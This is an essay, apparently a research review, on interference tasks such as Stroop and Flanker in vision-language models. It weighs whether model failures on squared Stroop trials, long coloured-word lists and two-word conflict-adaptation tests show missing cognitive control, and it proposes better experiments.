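This layout assumes that each trial uses only two characters. That fits the 180 images per trial type, because ten characters give 90 ordered pairs and each pair can be shown with the options in either order.

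The two middle rows can test the look-alike explanation, because each has one source of conflict. If the amount of conflict is all that matters, the two rows should be about equally hard. If models pick the look-alike, the second row should be much easier than the third, and the third should be about as hard as the fourth. Luo and colleagues report that accuracy was substantially higher in the second row than in the third for both letters and numbers. For letters, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the third and fourth rows (p = .39).

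In Stroop Squared, the order of the two mixed types was reversed. The look-alike explanation can account for this if models compare the written words more than the inks. Matching the words gives the right answer when only the options are incongruent, and the wrong answer when only the upper word is. The models did better on the first type, where text bias helps. This explanation accounts for both orders with one tendency, but it came after the results, so it needs a new test.

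Luo and colleagues left the mixed trials out of their analysis of model size because they knew of no suitable human data on how performance on these trials changes with processing time. That is reasonable for a comparison with people, but it removed the trials that best separate conflict from visual matching.

### What remains after matching and guessing

Process dissociation gives a rough estimate of how often models did anything other than match or guess. In the 2026 table, accuracy on squared Stroop trials was .591 for congruent trials and .366 for incongruent ones. The difference, .225, estimates how often the look-alike determined the answer. On the remaining .775 of trials, models chose the right option with probability .366/.775 = .472, compared with .5 for guessing between two options.

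| Squared task | Congruent | Incongruent | Captured | Right when not captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | .591 | .366 | .225 | .472 |
| Flanker, numbers | .578 | .344 | .234 | .449 |
| Flanker, letters | .564 | .329 | .235 | .430 |
| Objects with a word on top | .719 | .265 | .454 | .485 |
| Properties | .737 | .337 | .400 | .562 |
| General knowledge | .682 | .499 | .183 | .611 |

For the two classic tasks, the averages give no evidence that models followed the rule. Averages slightly below .5 may come from invalid answers, which count as wrong on both kinds of trial. The averages in the last two rows are more compatible with models following the rule.

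The calculation holds only if the two columns of accuracies cover fully congruent and fully incongruent trials. The table has only two columns for the squared tasks, but the design has four types of trial, so the accuracies depend on how any mixed trials were sorted. In Stroop Squared, a model that always matches word to word scores 100% and 0% in the two columns if trials are sorted by whether the upper word is congruent, but 50% in both if they are sorted by whether the options are congruent.

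An average can also hide capable models. Suppose 10% of models solved every squared Stroop trial. The averages would still come out at .591 and .366 if 22.5% of models always picked the look-alike, 53.2% guessed and 14.3% never gave a valid answer. That is possible, but Luo and colleagues report that no model in the 2025 panel came close to the ceiling on both fully congruent and fully incongruent trials. (The panel included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so this says little about the VLMs of late 2026.)

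Averaging across models can create a gradual curve even when no single model has one. Suppose that 16 of 20 medium-sized models guess and 4 pick the look-alike. Their average accuracy is 60% on fully congruent trials and 40% on fully incongruent ones. If 8 of 20 large models guess and 12 pick the look-alike, the averages are 80% and 20%. Plotted against size, these averages look like conflict that grows with further processing, even though each model is either guessing or picking the look-alike.

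### The best case for the analogy

Part of the argument holds despite these objections. A model can't fall reliably below chance by guessing or by failing to see the image, so the large models must have processed the misleading information. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied ten VLMs on conflicts such as a blue banana that a model calls yellow. Models that answered wrongly still encoded the visual evidence as strongly as models that answered correctly, which independently supports the view that such errors needn't be errors of vision.

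Luo and colleagues could also reply that picking the look-alike is what an analogy with people should predict. If Poth and Krause are right, people in the dip respond to the stimulus rather than to their goal, so someone who had to answer a squared trial within 350 milliseconds might well pick the copy of the target too. Matching would then be the habit that control has to overcome, and larger models would resemble people who have had enough time to form the habitual response but not enough to correct it.

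This is a fair reply, and a forced-response experiment with people on all four types of squared trial could support it. If people showed the same order of difficulty as the models, including the reversal between Stroop and Flanker, the resemblance in how people and models fail would be hard to dismiss. But evidence of control would also have to show recovery from the distractor's pull, and no model recovered on the squared tasks. On the standard tasks, Luo and colleagues infer recovery by comparing different models, but a large model that gets incongruent trials right may never have been drawn to the distractor.

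### Varying the processing within one model

If the analogy holds, a single model's accuracy on fully incongruent trials should start at chance, fall below it, and then rise above it as the model does more processing. Its accuracy on fully congruent trials should only rise. If the model instead matches by appearance, its accuracy on fully incongruent trials should fall below chance and stay there.

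In 2025, Luo and colleagues wrote that evaluation methods for VLMs didn't allow researchers to vary processing time. Reasoning models now make this possible. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how thinking changes the way language models interpret "some" and "or", stopped the models' reasoning at limits ranging from 64 to 2,048 tokens and made them answer. The weights and the prompt format stayed the same, so only the amount of thinking changed. The phrase that ended the reasoning mentioned limited time, which could have affected the answers, so a second version left the phrase out. The researchers also sorted uninterrupted answers by length. These methods would all work with Stroop Squared too.

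It would be better to shorten the models' reasoning than to lengthen it. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) forced models to keep reasoning by repeatedly adding the word "Wait", and accuracy didn't necessarily improve. If accuracy fell after forced thinking, the cause could therefore be the method rather than conflict.

More thinking also helps with tasks that contain no distractor. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, treats each model at each thinking level as a separate test taker and places them on one scale of ability. Raising thinking from low to medium increased scores by 0.42 on spatial and intuitive tasks and by 0.17 on tasks with constraints. Raising it from medium to high increased them by about 0.12 and 0.21, respectively. Different skills therefore improve at different stages, and a late improvement on incongruent trials might only mean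 that the squared rule takes many steps to apply.

A neutral version of the squared trial would help separate the two. The upper word could be RED in blue ink, with the options BLUE in green ink and YELLOW in green ink. The rule is the same, but neither option looks like the target, because neither shares its word or ink colour. If a model is at chance here, it can't apply the rule, and its errors on incongruent trials aren't evidence about control. If it does well here but falls below chance on fully incongruent trials, the look-alike option is misleading it.

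For models that answer without reasoning, layers can also substitute for time. The logit lens applies a model's final readout to its intermediate layers to show which answer each layer favours. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* used it on images that contradicted a written statement. LLaVA-v1.6, which followed the image only 9.2% of the time, settled on its answer in the middle of the network. Qwen2.5-VL, which followed the image 80.7% of the time, showed a sharp change of preference in the late layers.

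If that change goes from the text to the image, it looks much like a dip and recovery within one answer. A researcher could repeat the analysis on Stroop images and check whether the written word ranks higher in earlier layers and the ink color ranks higher in later ones, and whether the order reverses when the instruction is to read the word. The final readout may not suit early layers, so a layer that appears to be at chance may contain information that the readout can't decode.

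Comparing sizes within the same model family would be more convincing. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (2025) arranged three VLMs by size and found large differences in how they resolved conflicts between image and text, but two came from the LLaVA-OneVision family and the third was BLIP-2, so size and family changed together. The models in *When to Think and When to Look* would be a better choice, because they come in three sizes within each family, with and without thinking. If the dip and the recovery appeared in the same order as size increased within several families, and again as thinking increased within single models, that would justify using parameter count as a substitute for time.

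## Testing whether failure on long word lists shows missing control

Most of the Stroop images described so far contained one coloured word. Stroop's own students named the colours of 100 words in a row, and Patel and colleagues used lists to test how long two leading models of 2024 could keep this up. Both did much worse as the lists grew. In a March 2025 preprint, the researchers concluded that executive control is missing from the transformer itself, the attention-based architecture of nearly all current language models. They make much the same argument in the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026. If they are right, other models with this architecture should have the same fault.

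### The lists and the scores

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received images of 1 to 40 words and had to read the words or name their colours. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) lists five conditions: words in matching colours, words in conflicting colours, a mixture of the two, neutral office words, and strings of X's. Each string had the same number of characters as the corresponding colour word, according to heise's *Stroop effect*.

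GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both read the words and named the colours of the X's almost perfectly. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that on lists where every word conflicted with its ink colour, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% with 5 words to 57% with 10, 22% with 20 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% with 20 words and 24% with 40. People stay at around 95% in tests lasting up to an hour.

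Dolan gives lower figures of 1% for GPT-4o with 20 and 40 words and 10% for Claude with 40. These probably come from the mixed lists. The PNAS Nexus press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, matches TechRadar on the conflicting lists and reports near 0% accuracy for the conflicting words in mixed lists.

These scores date from about the start of 2025. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They call the gains over the older models "slight" and say the deficiencies continue.

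GPT-4o's scores look different as numbers of words. (This assumes that accuracy means the share of words named correctly.)

| Words in the list | GPT-4o's accuracy | Words named correctly | Accuracy if only the first five were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 4.6 | 100% |
| 10 | 57% | 5.7 | 50% |
| 20 | 22% | 4.4 | 25% |
| 40 | 15% | 6.0 | 12.5% |

GPT-4o named about five colours correctly however long the list was. It may have followed the instruction for about five items and then started reading the words instead, or its accuracy may have dropped across the whole list. These possibilities call for different explanations, and accuracy at each position would show which happened.

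### The case for a missing mechanism

Patel argued to Dolan that models read far more words in training than they name colours, so reading is their strongest response. To override it, a system needs top-down modulation, in which a goal gives one representation priority from the start and inhibits its competitors. Transformer attention only gives the competitors less weight, so the constraint is "soft" and fails as the list grows.

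The strongest evidence that these failures show missing control is the contrast between colour words and X's. A model that can name the colours of forty strings of X's can see the colours, understand the request and produce forty answers in order. Near-perfect reading shows that it can also make out the words. Dolan reports that when the models failed, they went back to reading the words, which is the error we would expect from a loss of control. Misunderstanding the instruction is also unlikely to explain the failures, since GPT-4o got 91% right with five words.

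These controls are better than those in most of the VLM studies, but they rule out some rival explanations only in their simplest form.

### Losing the place and mixing up the colours

If a model skips the sixth word of a forty-word list but names every other colour correctly, scoring position by position compares every answer after the fifth with the wrong word. With four equally common inks, about a quarter of those later answers will still match by chance, so a single omission lowers the score to about 34%. Aligning the two sequences before scoring, as software does when it compares two versions of a text, avoids this.

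The results with X's rule out a general difficulty with keeping one's place, because that should be at least as hard in a row of identical strings. But readable words could create a difficulty of their own. If a model answers "blue" for the word GREEN in blue ink and then searches for "blue" to find its place, it will find the word BLUE somewhere else in the list. This error can't happen with X's because they contain no color words.

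The error rate is another clue to why models fail on long lists. A model that loses its place scores near chance, whereas one that consistently reads the words instead of naming their ink colors scores zero on conflicting words. Patel and colleagues wrote in a March 2025 conference abstract that performance fell "toward chance levels", but the published abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes a "near-total performance collapse". heise reports some decline even on forty-word lists in which every word matched its ink. A model that had switched to reading would have got those right, so at least a few errors must have another cause.

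Binding means attaching each colour to the right word. A model may register the words GREEN and RED and the inks blue and yellow but lose track of which ink belongs to which word. The X's test this poorly because the strings differ only in length and colour. The office words are a better test because a model also has to attach colours to them, and they don't name a competing colour. Both models did better on neutral lists than on conflicting ones, so binding alone is unlikely to explain the collapse. Binding may still contribute, because heise reports that the X's were the only condition without errors.

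The press release includes a screenshot from 10 January 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received, without any instruction, a list of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours. It recognised the Stroop test and listed each word with its colour, but got only seven of the ten right. Patel and colleagues conclude that recognising the task isn't enough to engage conflict resolution. But listing these pairs doesn't require suppressing the words, so the three errors could just as well be binding errors.

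In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, neighbouring words share no colours. Researchers could extend this design from pairs of words to whole lists to distinguish errors caused by reading the word from binding errors and from losing place in the list. The paper's six colours are enough for this.

### Smaller print

A forty-word image usually has smaller print than a five-word one, and many VLMs shrink large images before processing them. The matched X's show that the colours were still visible at that size, though possibly weaker than in the five-word image.

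Suppose a conflicting word always lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 5.7 compared with a string of X's. GPT-4o would then score 91%, 57%, 22% and 15% on conflicting words if its accuracy on the X's fell only from 99.97% to 99.7%, 98.8% and 98.1%. A modest weakening of the colour signal, which would barely change accuracy on the X's, could therefore cause the whole drop on conflicting words without any change in how strongly the words interfere.

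The value of 5.7 is only an illustration, and support for the colour may weaken for reasons that aren't visual. In Cohen and colleagues' network, a weaker task signal also reduces that support. We can't tell from near-perfect performance on X's whether the cause is small print or failing control.

### Earlier answers steering later ones

A generative model produces its list one answer at a time, and each answer becomes part of the input for the next. If it reads one word by mistake, its answers so far fit the instruction a little less well and look a little more like reading. Similarly, Hu and Lewis found that inserting errors into a model's earlier answers in the n-back task made it drift further from the rule. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) proposes a mathematical mechanism for such changes partway through an output, in which a single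 attention head can switch from one kind of continuation to another.

The X's don't rule out this explanation, because they give the model no second task to drift into. The mixed lists provide some support for it. When a word matches its ink, reading the word also gives the correct answer, so a mixed list gives the model a run of answers that partly fits the wrong rule of reading the words. In a list where every word conflicts with its ink, each correct answer contradicts that rule. Accuracy on conflicting words was indeed much lower in mixed lists.

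Steering can't fully explain Claude's scores. Claude named about 15 colours correctly in a twenty-word list but fewer than 10 in a forty-word list, so it must have done worse on the first twenty words of the longer list than on the whole shorter list. It had no more earlier answers to mislead it during those twenty words than it had in the shorter list, so something about the longer image must have affected it from early on.

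Steering also conflicts only partly with Patel and colleagues' account, which describes goal maintenance as holding on to an instruction and continuing to follow it. A person who began naming colours and drifted into reading the words would have failed to maintain the goal, whatever caused the drift.

Three changes to the experiment would help to separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Five words in tiny print | Forty words, but name only one marked word | Forty words in full-size print |
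|---|---|---|---|
| Small print weakens the colours | poor | poor | good |
| The model loses its place, or its earlier answers mislead it | good | good | poor |
| Control weakens as more words compete | good | poor | poor |

The last column requires a model that accepts large images without shrinking them. If more than one explanation is right, which is possible, the results will fall between the rows.

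### Are reasoning and code cheating?

TechRadar reports that GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can write and run code that does the task flawlessly. Patel told Dolan that reasoning in steps or generating code is "really just avoiding it", and compared both to blurring your vision to avoid reading the words.

The comparison works well for code. A program that measures the colour of the pixels is acting as a colour meter, which nobody would accept in a human Stroop test. It never processes the word, so p in the formula p(1 − c) is zero, and a perfect score doesn't show whether the model can resolve conflict.

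Written reasoning does not remove the conflict, because a model that writes "word 7 says GREEN, the ink is red" still has to get the ink colour from an image that contains the word. Numbering the words helps the model keep its place, and restating the question may strengthen the task signal. People can do something similar by silently reminding themselves to name the colour. Reasoning also helped models in the text Flanker task of de Langis and colleagues, though perhaps mainly by helping them count letters.

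More importantly for Patel and colleagues' claim, the same transformer writes the reasoning, using its attention to produce each intermediate word and read it back. If a model without tools solves the list this way, the transformer has resolved the conflict in more steps. Restricting the claim to answers given without intermediate text would make the comparison with people less natural, because Stroop's students took about 1.1 seconds per word and could look directly at each one. The closest equivalent for a VLM would be a tool that crops the image to one word at a time, which removes the problem of small print but leaves the conflict in place.

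Whether to allow an aid should depend on what the score is for. To test the base mechanism, meaning what the network does with the word and the ink when both are present, researchers should switch tools off and report answers with and without reasoning. Answers reached with code should count if the claim is about what the deployed product can do, since someone who needs a model to sort colour-coded labels won't mind if it measures pixels.

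What a deployed model can do also depends on whether it uses an available aid, such as running code. Patel says that some models don't run code consistently. If a model ran code on half of the forty-word lists and scored 100%, and answered the rest directly and scored 15%, its average would be 57.5%. That would look like moderate interference, although the model never showed moderate interference on any list. Choosing to run code may itself be a form of control, since the model picks a strategy that serves the goal, but the Stroop task is supposed to measure a different ability.

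### From a few models to an architecture

According to the published abstract, transformer attention is "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflict over long contexts. That claim covers every transformer, whatever its size or training. Results from five models can't establish it, particularly as all five were probably trained on far more reading than colour naming. Patel himself says that models have this imbalance. It could explain the failures without any limit in the architecture.

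*Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* argues more generally that describing the transformer design explains little about how a trained model works, because training data, scale and later adjustments also matter. In a VLM, the image encoder matters too, since it may lose colour information before the language model receives it.

The argument about soft constraints is more specific, and part of it is correct. An attention head gives every position a score and converts the scores into weights that are never exactly zero. If the target's score is higher by g than each of the n − 1 others, its weight is

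weight on target = 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)).

Attention can spread out as a list grows. With g = 3, the target gets 83% of the weight among 5 positions but only 34% among 40. Raising g to about 5.3 restores the 83%, and nothing in the design prevents a network from learning this larger gap. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies this flattening in a simplified model and analyses a remedy that multiplies the scores by a factor that grows slowly with context length. A network with this remedy is still a transformer. Flattening alone should also affect the X's.

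It is also unclear whether people have the hard constraint that Patel finds missing. If they did, the word would have no influence, and there would be no Stroop effect. The unattended word pathway also stays slightly active in Cohen and colleagues' network.

A direct test of an architecture would train networks on the task and examine their internal workings. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) did this with the n-back task. Accuracy fell as n increased, and it was higher at positions where the network attended more to the item n steps back. This links the failure to attention much more closely than a test of GPT-4o can, but it doesn't show that a larger network, or one with more training, would fail. For the Stroop task, researchers could train identical transformers on different proportions of reading and colour naming. If the collapse in accuracy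 moved to longer lists or disappeared as colour naming became more common, training would be a better explanation than architecture.

Results from 2026 also suggest that not all transformers strongly favour the written word. In the 2026 revision of Luo and colleagues' *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, only 4 of 43 models strongly preferred the word in the Stroop task. Hou and colleagues (July 2026) used a text version of the task and found excess interference in every model family, which is consistent with a common cause. But only four of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters answered with the word more often than people did. Both studies used single items, so neither contradicts the finding about long lists. No one seems to have published a repeat of the list experiment with a model released in 2026, and the 2025 scores shouldn't be used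 as a substitute.

Patel concedes that models could probably handle longer lists reliably with more training data, but he expects this to produce control specific to the task, not the general kind that works without heavy training. This is a weaker claim than saying that models have a fundamental limit, and the list experiment doesn't test it because it used only one type of conflict. A better test would train one model on long Stroop lists and another, for the same amount, on lists of coloured X's. Both would then face a conflict they hadn't practised, such as counting the digits in 444. If the model trained on Stroop lists improved more on the new conflict, it would have learned something more general than how to name the colours of words.

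## Looking for adjustment between trials and for the mechanism inside the model

Long lists of conflicting words made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet less accurate. In people, by contrast, the congruency effect is usually smaller after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one, which psychologists call conflict adaptation. Finding this in a VLM would support the regulation claim if simpler explanations were ruled out.

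### How one trial affects the next

Gratton, Coles and Donchin (1992) first reported conflict adaptation in *Optimizing the Use of Information*, using a Flanker task. After an incongruent trial, people responded faster than usual on incongruent trials but more slowly on congruent ones, and their errors changed in the same direction. The flankers had less influence, whether they helped or hurt. Gratton and colleagues proposed that people either respond early, while still taking in the whole row, or wait until they have focused on the target, depending on how useful they expect the flankers to be.

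Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, used the finding to fill a gap in earlier theories. In Cohen and colleagues' network, the experimenter decides how active the task unit is. Botvinick and colleagues wanted the network to set this itself, so they added a unit that measures conflict. *Strategic attention to memory* describes the measure as the product of the competing responses' activations, which is high only when both are active. Conflict on one trial then determines the strength of control on the next:

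C(t + 1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β).

C is control, E is conflict, t is the trial number, and λ sets how slowly control changes. For the Flanker task, λ = 0.5, α = 4.41 and β = 1.08. In that task, C is the attention to the middle position, and the two sides equally split the rest of a fixed total of 3.

In an example with invented values, C starts at 1.8, and conflict is 0.05 on a congruent trial and 0.30 on an incongruent one. After a congruent trial, C falls to 1.55 and each side gets 0.72. After an incongruent trial, C rises to 2.10 and each side gets 0.45, so the flankers have less influence on the next response.

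The simulation reproduced the pattern that Gratton and colleagues had found. Similar loops reproduced the smaller Stroop effect in lists with many incongruent trials, and people's tendency to respond more slowly and accurately after an error. Botvinick and colleagues link the conflict measure to the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. *Anterior cingulate conflict monitoring and adjustments in control*, a Stroop brain-imaging study, supports this link by showing that conflict-related activity in this area predicted both greater activity in the prefrontal cortex and adjustments in behaviour, even after the researchers controlled for repeated stimuli.

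### Repetition and prediction

Repeated stimuli matter because they can produce conflict adaptation without any change in control. Ulrich Mayr and colleagues argued this in *Conflict adaptation effects in the absence of executive control* (2003), tracing the effect to memory for specific stimuli.

Suppose that in a two-colour Stroop task, people take 600 milliseconds on congruent trials and 700 on incongruent ones regardless of the previous trial, except that they respond 60 milliseconds faster when exactly the same stimulus repeats.

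| Previous trial, current trial | Exact repetitions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent, congruent | half | 570 ms |
| Congruent, incongruent | none | 700 ms |
| Incongruent, congruent | none | 600 ms |
| Incongruent, incongruent | half | 670 ms |

The congruency effect is 130 milliseconds after a congruent trial and 70 after an incongruent one, although attention never changed. Deleting the repetitions afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem. With two colours, the only incongruent stimulus that can follow RED in green ink without repeating it is GREEN in red ink, so the correct answer is the word the person just ignored. People are often slow to respond to something they have just ignored, and this slowing could hide a real adjustment in the remaining trials.

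Learned word-colour pairs are another problem. Schmidt and Besner (2008), in *The Stroop Effect*, reanalysed data from 16 people who saw some words mostly in one ink colour. Responses were about 25 milliseconds faster when the word and ink went together 75% of the time than when they did so 50% of the time, and no slower at 25% than at 50%. The congruency effect was about the same at all three levels, which suggests that people were using the word to predict the ink rather than changing how much attention they paid to the word.

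Their analysis concerned the proportion of congruent trials, but the same learning can affect trial sequences. In the usual four-colour design, where RED appears most often in red ink, an incongruent trial involves a failed prediction as well as a conflict, and either could change how people respond on the next trial.

Schmidt (2018), in *Evidence against conflict monitoring and adaptation*, adds timing to the list. People who have just responded quickly are ready to do so again, which helps mainly on congruent trials. In a later opinion paper, *Is conflict adaptation adaptive?*, he questions whether adjusting after every conflict would improve performance much, because when the order is random, one trial doesn't predict whether the next will be incongruent.

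Better designs have removed some of these problems. In *Congruency Sequence Effects without Feature Integration or Contingency Learning Confounds*, Schmidt and Weissman (2014) found robust conflict adaptation in a task where the distractor appears before the target. One version of this approach alternates between horizontal and vertical arrows, so no arrow direction can repeat from one trial to the next.

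Results for Stroop and Flanker are less consistent. Schmidt reports that experiments of this kind found no congruency sequence effect in either task. Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues (2014), in *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0*, controlled for repetitions and learned pairs and found the effect in both. *Distributional analyses reveal the individual differences in congruency sequence effect* reports it for Stroop and for a Flanker task with words, but not for a Flanker task with letters.

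Removing these confounds doesn't prove that people monitor conflict. After an incongruent trial, people in some experiments were faster on incongruent trials than on congruent ones. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* also mentions such reversals, especially in the Simon task. Paying less attention to a distractor can shrink its effect to zero, but it can't make a conflicting distractor helpful. Schmidt suggests that people expect another mismatch, so an arrow pointing left makes them prepare to press right.

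Schmidt accepts that people control their attention but doubts that they adjust it after each conflict. He finds a "light switch" account more plausible, in which people start to focus when they notice that the task contains conflicts and then stay focused.

In 2019, Senne Braem and colleagues, including both Schmidt and Bugg, published recommendations for such experiments. Consecutive trials should share no stimuli or responses, and the distractor shouldn't predict the answer. To study the effect of a whole list, researchers should use some items to create the conflict and measure the effect on other, unbiased items.

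### Two coloured words in one image

For a VLM, both trials have to be in the same input, because nothing carries over between separate conversations. Xiaoyang Hu did this in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* by putting two coloured words in one image.

Hu showed models two colour words, either side by side or one above the other. There were six colours, and the two words shared none, so each layout gives 30 sequences in which both words are congruent, 120 in which only the second is incongruent, 120 in which only the first is incongruent, and 360 in which both are incongruent. Hu measured the log-probability of the correct second colour. In 12 of 13 models, it was higher for an incongruent second word when the first word was also incongruent. The pattern was similar in both layouts.

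The exception was Qwen2.5 VL 72B, which showed the reverse difference. It was 100% accurate in every condition, and Hu suspects a ceiling effect. A ceiling may explain a small difference, but it doesn't explain a reversed one. Log-probabilities can still differ when accuracy is perfect, and the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family showed the usual pattern even though it also scored 100%.

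The design controls well for the confounds from human research. No colour repeats between the words, and the model can't learn word-colour pairs across separate sequences. Each of the 30 incongruent combinations for the second word, such as GREEN in yellow ink, appears four times after a congruent word and twelve times after an incongruent one, so both averages weight every combination equally.

However, the model receives both words before it gives its first answer, whereas a person finishes one trial before seeing the next. Having two conflicting words in the image might therefore affect processing whether or not the model has completed the first trial. Researchers could show the second word in a new image after the model has named the first ink. They could also keep the original images and ask only for the second ink. If the advantage stays the same in that case, it doesn't depend on having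 named the first ink.

Hu's criterion is also narrower than conflict adaptation in people, since it compares only incongruent second words. A model that did better on every kind of second word after an incongruent first word would meet this criterion, even if its congruency effect stayed the same. The full test would compare the congruency effect after each kind of first word.

### The first answer as a worked example

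A correct answer to an incongruent first word is also an example of the rule, whereas a correct answer to a congruent one is equally consistent with reading the word. Hu acknowledges that conflict may help models understand the task, and that this could explain part of the apparent adaptation.

This could be a large part. Suppose the instruction leaves a model with a probability of 84% for the rule "name the ink" and 16% for "read the word". Under either rule, it gives the matching answer 98% of the time and the other answer 2% of the time. After a congruent first word, its chance of naming the second ink correctly is

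.84 × .98 + .16 × .02 = .826,

an error rate of 17.4%. After a correctly answered incongruent word, the probability of the ink rule rises to

(.84 × .98)/(.84 × .98 + .16 × .02) = .996,

and the error rate falls to 2.4%. InternVL 3.5 4B, the model that Hu studied most closely, had error rates of 17.5% and 2.5%. Two adjustable numbers can easily fit two error rates, so the match isn't evidence that this is what happened. It does show that becoming more certain about the rule could produce the whole difference.

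I think greater certainty about the rule could reasonably be called a form of control, because it strengthens the task signal. But the two accounts still differ on what triggers the change, which is conflict under conflict monitoring and information about the task under the worked-example account. Researchers could separate them by changing the first item and supplying its answer, then comparing the response to the second word with the response after a congruent first word.

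| First item and supplied answer | If conflict is the trigger | If the example matters |
|---|---|---|
| BLUE in red ink, "red" | second word easier | second word easier |
| XXXX in red ink, "red" | little change | second word easier |
| BLUE in red ink, "blue" | second word easier | second word harder |

The x's show that the task is to name the ink, but they cause no conflict between colour words. The last row has a lot of conflict but demonstrates the wrong rule. Hu and Lewis's n-back results suggest that a wrong earlier answer would make the model perform worse, but if the model copies the rule behind that answer, the copying could also hide a smaller benefit from control.

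Longer sequences would also help distinguish temporary adjustment from a lasting change. In Botvinick and colleagues' Flanker simulation, the influence of earlier control halves with each trial, so several congruent trials should undo most of the adjustment. If the model has learned the rule from one incongruent example, or if that example has flipped Schmidt's light switch, the benefit should last through those trials.

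### Removing features from InternVL

Hu also looked inside InternVL 3.5 4B using transcoders, separate networks that approximate a layer's computation with many features, only a few of which should be active at a time. Hu then grouped features that were active together across layers.

The word RED and the ink colour red each had one group of features in the early layers and another in the late layers, and the word and colour groups partly overlapped. The word group was larger in the early layers, and the colour group was larger in the late ones. Hu compares the early difference to people's greater practice at reading, but the number of features doesn't measure pathway strength, meaning how strongly each group affects the answer.

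Hu looked for features related to conflict by subtracting the average activity for a congruent word followed by an incongruent one from the activity for two incongruent words. This identified a group of features in layers 24 and 25. Hu then set these features to zero and ran the task again.

| Incongruent second word | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Errors after a congruent first word | 17.5% | 59.2% |
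| Errors after an incongruent first word | 2.5% | 20.8% |
| Difference in percentage points | 15.0 | 38.4 |
| Difference in log-odds | 2.11 | 1.71 |

Removing the features gives stronger evidence than a correlation between them and the type of trial. Errors increased when Hu did this, so the model depends on whatever the removal took away. However, an incongruent first word still helped. If these features were responsible for that benefit, removing them should have made the two error rates similar. Instead, the difference more than doubled in percentage points and shrank by only about a fifth in log-odds. The features seem to help the model name conflicting words, but they probably aren't the main cause of its apparent adaptation.

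Removal had little effect when the second word was congruent. Reading a congruent word also gives the right answer, so damage to colour naming lowers accuracy less on congruent trials. In the hand-worked version of Cohen and colleagues' network, when the word adds 0.20, halving the colour's contribution of 0.90 lowers accuracy by 6 points on congruent trials and by 21 on incongruent ones, although the task signal and the word's influence are unchanged. Hu's result could therefore come from features that support colour naming rather than from a mechanism specific to conflict. Testing with coloured x's would help distinguish these explanations, because there would be no word to supply the answer.

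Hu describes the group as dense, meaning that its features are active in many contexts, and found no clear interpretation for them. They may serve a general function. After their removal, the model sometimes gave "ink" as its second answer, which it had never done before. Someone who had lost the ability to suppress the printed word would say that word, so answering "ink" suggests broader damage. Setting a usually active feature to zero can also put the network in a state it never normally enters. Replacing each feature's activity with its average would disturb the network less, and removing equally active features chosen at random would show how much damage to expect from any removal in those layers.

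The transcoders add further uncertainty because they came from Qwen 3 4B, the base for InternVL's language component, and InternVL's weights have changed since then. Hu argues that the removal results show the features are still meaningful. Those results show that the features overlap with something the model uses, but a transcoder from Qwen could still mix several functions or miss part of the relevant one.

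The comparison used to find the group of features also confounds conflict with the number of colours. An image with two incongruent words contains four different colours, counting both words and inks, whereas one with a congruent first word contains three. Some of the features may therefore respond to the extra colour rather than to conflict.

### What a mechanism of control would have to do

A convincing mechanism would have to support whichever attribute of the stimulus the instruction asks for. It should matter much more on trials with conflict than on trials without it. If the claim is about general cognitive control, the same mechanism should also help in the Flanker task. The table compares what should happen after removing three kinds of features from the model.

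| Task | General control | Colour naming | General answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the ink of conflicting words | much worse | worse | worse |
| Name the ink of x's | little change | worse | worse |
| Read faint words in conflicting ink | worse, with more ink answers | little change | worse |
| Find the middle arrow among conflicting ones | much worse | little change | worse |
| Identify a single arrow | little change | little change | worse |

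The words in the third row are faint because reading ordinary print may need so little control that removing control would have no visible effect. The tasks without conflict should be about as difficult for the intact model as those with conflict, which could be arranged by, for example, making the x's pale. Otherwise, the same damage could show up only in the harder task. A small loss on the x's would still be compatible with damage to control, since weakening the task unit in Cohen and colleagues' network also affected plain colour naming.

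Suitable models for the reversed instruction already exist. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, most models did about equally well at naming the colour and reading the word. The researchers suggest that this balance may reflect better control, because such models can suppress either the colour or the word. It could also mean that neither interferes much with the other. Removing the same internal features under both instructions would help distinguish between these explanations.

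If the features failed the Flanker test, that would rule out a general mechanism, but they could still provide control specific to Stroop. People's Stroop and Flanker scores barely correlate, and Schmidt describes mixed results on whether conflict in one task reduces interference in another. A positive result in a VLM would be informative because, if BLUE in red ink made the model better at a conflicting row of arrows, its Stroop answer couldn't have helped by showing which arrow to report.

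### Conflicts between an image and other information

Studies that give VLMs contradictory information from two sources suggest other candidates for a control mechanism. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* tried to separate detecting a conflict from resolving it in LLaVA-OV-7B. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, could detect the conflict from intermediate layers. The attention patterns associated with detection and resolution diverged at different stages of the network.

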